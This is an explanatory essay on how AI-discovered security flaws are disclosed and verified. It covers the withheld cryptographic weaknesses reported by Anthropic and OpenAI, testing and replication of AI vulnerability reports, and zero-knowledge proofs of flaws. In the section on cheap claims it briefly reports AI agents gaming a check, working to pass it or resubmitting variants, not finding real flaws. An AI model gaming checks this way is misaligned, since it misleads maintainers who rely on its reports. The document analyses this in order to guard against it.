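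On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, and two other US cyber security offices announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. Officials said the discoveries do not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum systems. Eight large technology companies endorsed the advice. Edoardo Persichetti, a researcher in mathematical cryptography, said that such a warning from the NSA was quite rare and had surprised him (Paoletto 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

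The warning came two days after the lattice papers and confused many people. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported that the papers had contributed to it. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) quoted experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. They described the public evidence fairly, but people would not expect to see evidence if the discoveries were secret.

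In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses of its own accord in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Because these weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, they have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

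The public knows that two competing companies and several government agencies agree that the weaknesses are real. This is better evidence than one company's word, but weaker than confirmation by two unrelated laboratories, because the companies' models learned from much of the same literature and the companies consulted the government about what to disclose. The companies also did not specify in their statement whether they had found the same weakness.

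The companies' behaviour is some further evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. That is expensive, so they presumably take the findings seriously. But they would have had to move eventually because of quantum computers, and how quickly they are moving doesn't show how severe the new weaknesses are.

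Outsiders cannot check which systems the new attacks affect, how much faster they are, or whether they need a quantum computer. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), by the security researcher Christopher Soghoian, collects attempts to infer the answers. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main public-key method on the web. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, studied which systems the NSA wanted operators to remove and guessed that the discovery might be an attack on common elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve was "broken", but added that cryptographers use this word differently from other people. They might call a curve broken because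 of an attack that nobody could ever run. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advice.

These accounts support similar conclusions, but nobody outside the briefings can tell how many of them are independent. Valsorda reasoned from the official advice, much as the Graz researchers reasoned from a Linux patch in 2017.

NIST's statement of 3 December doesn't resolve the matter. Soghoian points out that NIST expressed confidence after assessing the research Anthropic had reported, apparently the published lattice papers. NIST did not name any older system that the private discoveries affect, but it promised a faster timetable for retiring systems that quantum computers could break.

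### The argument over withholding

In July, Anthropic wrote that researchers should consider what to do if a model found an attack with immediate effects on real systems. An embargo on a software vulnerability usually lasts until the vendor has a fix, but when the weakness is in the mathematics, every product that relies on it has to switch to another system, which can take years. Publishing the attack method early would give attackers a long time to use it.

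Secrecy also hinders defenders less here than it often does. A maintainer needs to know where a software flaw is to fix it, but an organisation that uses older public-key systems can move to the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast interview that code-breaking matters so much to national security that the government is right to decide who sees what, and when.

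Soghoian objects that people panic when they lack solid information, and that a hasty replacement can take down important systems. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, which depend on digital signatures, fell sharply that week. On 5 December a US official felt the need to tell Caputo and colleagues that people did not have to hoard food. An organisation that cannot replace everything at once also has trouble deciding what to replace first if it doesn't have the names of the affected systems.

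Another objection concerns the NSA, which both breaks and protects codes. Soghoian writes that many people in the field distrust the agency, and that only those with access to classified information can tell whether it already knew about the weaknesses. As he understands it, the outside experts who know the details have promised secrecy and would risk losing access if they spoke. An independent panel therefore cannot do for these findings what CIRG did publicly for the lattice papers.

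The secrecy may also extend to future research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story from 6 December, cites two anonymous sources who say Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. They also say the NSA has proposed security clearances for people doing sensitive work, limits on what customers can do with commercial models, and a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements.

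The case for stopping research is weaker than the case for keeping one method secret. Soghoian argues that foreign companies will do the work anyway, and one of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause. Some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own results if the government classified them. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

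A temporary embargo is easier to defend if people know when it will end. Anthropic and OpenAI gave a target date for moving their own systems, but not for publishing the weaknesses. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers, let them speak publicly, and have NIST speak for it instead of the NSA.

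## Checking an AI finding that fits no known category

Suppose a maintainer receives a report in which an AI describes odd behaviour in a program and calls it a security flaw. The demonstration works on the maintainer's own machine, but the behaviour matches no entry in CWE, the filter for incoming reports has marked it as a probable false alarm, and the maintainer has never seen anything like it. The earlier cases suggest three arguments about how to treat such a report. These arguments rest on a few discoveries, nearly all made by people, so they may not apply equally well to findings by AI.

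### Effects without a category

The first argument is that people can find evidence of an effect before a category for it exists, so the lack of a category is no reason to reject a report. Miller's group crashed the C shell with a formatting directive ten years before programmers recognized format string bugs as a class. PHP's developers heard in 2020 that very long variables could exhaust PHP's memory, six years before Calif turned this into an attack.

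These examples have the same selection effect as other histories of security, since nobody has counted the unexplained crashes that never led to a discovery. Ruiu had three years of unexplained effects in his laboratory and no new malware to show for them. The argument is therefore a reason to keep the report, but not to believe it. The maintainer can record what happened, the version and the conditions, so that somebody can revisit the report if a related finding appears.

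### Categories inside the check

The second argument is that every detector and triage form already contains categories, so a flaw that fits none of them tends to look like noise or expected behaviour. *Antiproof* (2026) describes an AI system that builds detectors and then tries to prove that an attacker could exploit what they find. The system counts a flaw as exploitable if the attacker gains a new capability, such as running code, reading files, getting past a login or stopping a service. The programs it examined had no precise statement of their security rules, so language models inferred the rules from official documentation.

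This is a sensible way to look for known kinds of flaw, but a new class often breaks an assumption that nobody wrote down, so documentation is a poor place to look for it. The test environment also limits what the system can find. Antiproof concentrates on software it can test in containers, virtual machines or QEMU, a program that imitates a whole computer. An imitated processor does not normally reproduce a real one's cache timing, so tests in QEMU could miss a flaw like Spectre.

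A check can instead set aside unexplained results for review. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) tested whether AI agents could write demonstrations of known flaws in large programs, including the engines that run JavaScript in browsers. The grader ran each demonstration on several builds of the program, including one with the flaw repaired. If the repaired build also crashed, the agent had probably not found the flaw it was looking for, and a simpler grader would have recorded a failure. The researchers investigated these cases and found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine in Google's Chrome browser. Google paid $20,000 for one of them. Both were memory errors, a very old class, but the same procedure could preserve evidence of a new class.

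Every detector needs some categories. Even Kettle's test for websites, which doesn't look for a particular response, depends on a rule that somebody had to think of first.

### Different checkers for different questions

The third argument is that judging whether a finding is real, whether it matters for security, whether it is new and how severe it is requires different kinds of knowledge, and therefore often different people. Anybody with suitable equipment can run a demonstration to check that the finding is real. The vendor and the organisations that use the product know what it is supposed to protect, and a specialist knows the earlier research. Estimating severity requires information about where the product is installed.

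In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) describe a serious flaw that their company's AI auditor found in a library for OpenVM, software that produces cryptographic proofs. They call the AI's output a candidate finding. People then confirmed that the flaw was real and exploitable, and worked out which projects it affected. Because the AI had supplied a detailed report and a small demonstration, they needed very little time to decide to send the finding to OpenVM.

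Judging whether a finding is new seems harder to leave to AI. *rTaste* (2026) had two models search the same archive of papers and judge whether each of 415 proposed experiments was new. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 387 to be distinct from existing work, while GPT-6.1 Sol judged only 298 to be. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At least one of the models was often wrong, and a maintainer who had asked only one would not have known there was any doubt.

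Dividing the work among specialists has disadvantages. Few volunteer projects have access to four kinds of specialist, and each checker may assume that another has examined the weakest point, much as researchers in 2016 assumed that Intel had tested its own processors. But the maintainer can repair a flaw without knowing whether it is new, so checking its novelty can usually wait.

### A worked example with invented numbers

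How much should a successful test change the maintainer's mind? The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 10,000 reports each claim a new class of vulnerability and that 2 percent of them are right. A test passes 90 percent of the real claims and 1 percent of the false ones. The chance that a claim is real once it has passed is

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.65.

| | Real claims | False claims | Share that are real |
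|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Passed one test | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| Also passed an independent test | 162 | about 1 | 99% |
| Also passed an exact copy of the first test | 180 | 98 | 65% |

A test that passes only 1 percent of false claims still leaves doubt about the claims that pass, because false claims outnumber real ones by 49 to 1 at the start. Of 9,800 false claims, 98 pass the first test, and a second independent test removes nearly all of them.

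The last row shows why the second test has to be independent. If the 98 false claims passed because of a wrong setting on the test machine, they will all pass again on a copy of that machine, and the maintainer will learn nothing. Even if the two tests share the fault behind only half of the 98 errors, about 49 false claims survive alongside 162 real ones, so 77 percent of the surviving claims are real instead of 99 percent. Ten AI agents that use the same model in the same environment may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

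A failed test can also be weak evidence against a claim. In the example above, a claim that fails the test has only a 0.2 percent chance of being real. But if the test was designed for older classes and passes just 10 percent of the real claims, a failure lowers the chance only from 2 percent to 1.8, which is too small a drop to justify closing the report.

In practice nobody knows these percentages. The pass rate for real claims is especially hard to estimate for a new kind of flaw, because there is no collection of confirmed examples to try the test on.

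### Cheap claims and tests that an AI can learn

AI makes the maintainer's position worse in several ways, including by increasing the volume of reports. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how Otto, who had no coding experience, used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours. The flaw was in an add-on for the website software WordPress that more than 40,000 sites use. Otto's finding was real, but a less careful person could produce a false report just as easily. If the example had ten times as many false claims and the same number of real ones, a claim that passed one test would have only a 16 percent chance of being real. Passing two independent tests would still raise that chance to 94 percent, but somebody would have to test nearly 100,000 reports.

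An AI may also work toward passing the check instead of finding a flaw, as some of Kettle's agents did. Even without any such tendency, it can simply keep trying. If it submits 100 independent variations of a false claim to a test with a 1 percent error rate, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Nearly all the real claims would pass too, so a reported success would raise the chance that a claim is real from 2 percent to only about 3. A maintainer who sees only the successful attempt cannot tell whether it was the first. It helps to ask how many attempts there were and to keep the final test where the AI cannot practise on it.

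The AI's explanation may not be reliable either. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a model that plays at grandmaster level. They could recognize human concepts, such as control of the centre, in its early layers with up to 85 percent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent. If something similar happens in models that look for flaws, an explanation in familiar terms may leave out what led to the finding, though it can still suggest what to test next.

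These objections conflict with the second argument. A strict filter is the easiest protection against a flood of reports, but it is also likely to reject a flaw that has no category. A project can reduce the conflict by asking reporters to show that a stated rule has been broken, whatever the type of flaw, though this would still have excluded the 2020 report about PHP.

### The experimenter's regress

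A new kind of flaw may need a new kind of test, and someone then has to judge whether that test works. In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins described a similar difficulty in physics, which he called the experimenter's regress. His main example was the search for gravitational waves, faint disturbances that Einstein's theory of gravity predicts.

In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected about seven gravitational waves a day with large aluminium bars, far more than theory allowed. According to Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, six other experiments found no waves. Weber criticized all six, and some of his opponents criticized five of them. To know whether a detector was good, the physicists had to know whether it gave the right answer, but the right answer depended on whether there were waves to detect. The scientists interviewed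 by the sociologist Harry Collins also judged the experiments by things like the experimenter's reputation, the university's prestige and even nationality.

Experimenters usually try to settle such disputes by calibrating the instrument with a known signal. Weber's critics used electrical pulses and concluded that their detectors were at least as sensitive as his. Collins argues that this need not have ended the dispute, because Weber could have denied that an electrical pulse resembles a gravitational wave.

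The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that calibration is a reasonable way to validate a result independently of how anyone interprets it (Perovic 2017, *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*). Collins complains that Franklin seems to read him as calling the critics irrational or replication impossible, and he denies both. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) finds common ground between them, arguing that the experiments alone may not have been enough to end the dispute, but that physicists also had good reasons to trust the critics more. According to an account in Nautilus, the critics' results were far more credible, and by 1975 physicists agreed that Weber had not supported his claim.

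In software, the equivalent of the electrical pulse is a known flaw planted to test a detector. Historical flaws are convenient for this, but an AI may have learned about them in training. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) analyzes mathematically what an evaluator can learn from a model that may have trained on the test questions. If the evaluator sees only the model's answers to those questions, accurate evaluation is possible only when nearly all the relevant inputs come from a small set, and real software is far more varied than that.

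*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) suggests planting newly made flaws in programs that bug bounty hunters search. The organiser can publish a sealed description of each flaw and open it later to prove that the flaw was there. New flaws avoid the problem of memory, but Collins's objection still applies, because the organiser can plant only kinds of flaw that somebody has thought of. A detector that finds every planted overflow may still miss a flaw that works differently.

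The regress is usually less serious in security than it was for Weber. His waves showed up only in the disputed detectors, but many flaws have a result that people can check without trusting the method that found them. A second person can put a long random secret where the program should protect it, then run the AI's demonstration to see whether it outputs the secret. If it does, and the secret could not have reached the AI some other way, the result is very unlikely to be luck. The problem remains when there is no such result, as with Kettle's response forking, which nobody has yet turned into a successful attack.

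### Repeating the test and publishing failures

Independent replication is the most direct remedy, but its value depends on what the second group changes. *Reproducibility of Scientific Results*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a survey of replication methods by Gómez, Juristo and Vegas. Repeating an experiment unchanged helps rule out chance. Changing the place, the people or the equipment can reveal a fault in the original set-up. Measuring the effect in a different way, or looking for it in a different population, tests how general it is.

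For the maintainer's report, rerunning the AI's program would only rule out a lucky run. Someone who writes a new program from the description and runs it on a separate machine could also expose a mistake in the first program, as Ducas did when he programmed Schnorr's factoring method himself. Trying the same idea on other vendors' products helps show whether it is a vulnerability class or a mistake in one product.

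A failed replication is useful to other people only if they hear about it. The Encyclopedia describes a case from psychology. In 2011, Daryl Bem published experiments that appeared to support extrasensory perception, and three independent attempts to repeat them failed. Four journals, including the one that had published Bem's paper, rejected the report of these failures because it was not original research. Security conferences also value novelty, so a researcher who spends a month failing to reproduce an attack may have trouble getting that result accepted.

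AI could make negative results much easier to collect, since a system can log every attempt. Anthropic said its lattice research had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG treated its findings on unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. But a failed search is weak evidence unless readers know how thorough it was. An AI company could list the conditions it tested, as Fogh did, and state which planted flaws its search had found.

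### Proving a flaw without revealing it

A finder may want to convince the vendor or the public that a flaw exists without giving attackers the method. A zero-knowledge proof makes this possible in principle, because it convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the evidence for it.

*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to ordinary software. Its system takes a program that everyone can read and a named class of flaw, such as writing outside a buffer. It combines the program, a simple imaginary processor and a check for that class into one very large logical circuit, which accepts a secret input only if that input triggers the flaw. The finder and the vendor then exchange messages that convince the vendor that the finder knows such an input. The vendor also learns an upper limit on how many steps the program takes to reach the flaw, but not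 where the flaw is.

The researchers tested Cheesecloth on three flaws that were already public, one each in GRIT (which converts images for a games console), FFmpeg (which plays video) and OpenSSL. The OpenSSL flaw was Heartbleed, which let outsiders read a server's private memory.

| Program | Steps | Time for the proof | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 5,000 | under 4 minutes | 845 megabytes |
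| FFmpeg | 79,000 | 1 hour 22 minutes | 19 gigabytes |
| OpenSSL | 1.3 million | about 37 hours | 460 gigabytes |

An ordinary processor runs 1.3 million steps in about a thousandth of a second, so the overhead is enormous. It might still be acceptable for a serious flaw, because the finder has to convince the vendor only once.

Cheesecloth is much less suitable for a flaw that fits no known class, because the finder has to choose the class before the proof begins. For Heartbleed, the researchers also had to mark where secrets enter and where data leaves in OpenSSL's code. A finder with a new kind of flaw would have to write a new check, and its wording might reveal the flaw. Cheesecloth's imaginary processor also has no cache and does not execute instructions speculatively, so the tool could not have proved Meltdown or Spectre.

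The finder can sometimes prove the damage without naming the flaw. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes how this could work for programs on a blockchain, a shared public record that often holds money. The finder would prove that some series of transactions, kept secret, would drain the program's funds from its present state. The proof doesn't have to specify the programmer's mistake, so the method could also cover an unnamed class of flaw. But it needs a system that records precisely who owns what, and most software doesn't do that.

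In March 2026 Google used a zero-knowledge proof for a related purpose, to show that quantum computers could break elliptic-curve cryptography with fewer resources than previously thought. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that others could verify the claim without seeing the details of the attack. The proof showed that a program had tested Google's secret design on 9,024 random inputs, found the answers correct and counted the operations.

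That program also had flaws. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a forged proof that Google's original checker accepted. The forged proof claimed a better design than Google's, with none of a resource-intensive type of operation that any real design would need. Google repaired the program, and the flaws did not affect its scientific claim. But anyone who had relied on Google's proof alone would have been relying on faulty software. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 more flaws in systems that produce such proofs, all since confirmed and repaired. A zero-knowledge proof, like a Lean proof, reduces what people have to check but does not remove the need to check.

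Google's secret lasted about two months, according to *The French have the Quantum Circuits* by Gidney (2026), one of the researchers behind the proof. André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, then published a similarly efficient design after combining ideas from the group's earlier papers. (Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, says the secret lasted only a few days, but Gidney was closer to the events.) Gidney now favours open publication. He argues that a public secret attracts people to the problem, that knowing a solution exists makes it easier to find, and that criminals can learn from the proof whom to threaten for the details.

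His experience is a strong argument against using these proofs to keep a method secret for years, but a weaker one against using them during a short embargo, since two months is often long enough to repair a program. A zero-knowledge proof might let outsiders confirm the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding. But the statement to be proved would probably have to name the affected system, which the companies have not done publicly.

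### Learning what the machine has noticed

A vendor can repair one flaw without understanding how an AI found it, but people need to understand the general idea behind the flaw to find others of the same kind. Research on chess offers some evidence that people can learn such ideas from a machine.

Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, studied AlphaZero, a program that had mastered chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal calculations for patterns that might represent concepts. They kept a pattern only if another AI could learn it and it contained information not found in human games. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles.

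*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that all four players improved, with scores rising from 0 to 42 percent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44. The researchers call the human study preliminary, and it used so few puzzles that one or two make a visible difference to a score. Practice alone may also account for some of the gain. The results are encouraging but do not show how much ordinary players would learn, let alone programmers.

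In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people will need new words for machine concepts. They accept that a longer description in ordinary language may be possible, but say that people cannot combine or reuse a paragraph as easily as a word. They also expect machine concepts to move further from human ones as models improve, because a system that outperforms people must know things people don't.

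A maintainer who files an AI finding under the nearest CWE entry may overlook how it differs from that category. Familiar names can cause the same problem in research on language models. Researchers once found a part of a model that responded to positive and negative text, and called it the "sentiment neuron". That name makes it easy to assume that the model's concept of sentiment is the same as ours, while a new word would remind people to look for differences.

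Hewitt and colleagues also tried the idea in practice, adding new words to a language model and training only those words until they controlled the length or variety of its answers. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) extended this work by prompting models to explain what their new words meant. The model correctly described the effect of one word, which had been trained to produce wrong answers, though not every question produced a useful description.

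The researchers could judge that description because they had trained the word themselves. Nobody already knows the right description of a concept behind an AI's security finding, but people can test whether a proposed description helps them find the same mistake in programs the AI has never examined. Moore and Evans passed a similar test in June 2000, when they found format string bugs in other software within days of learning what to look for.
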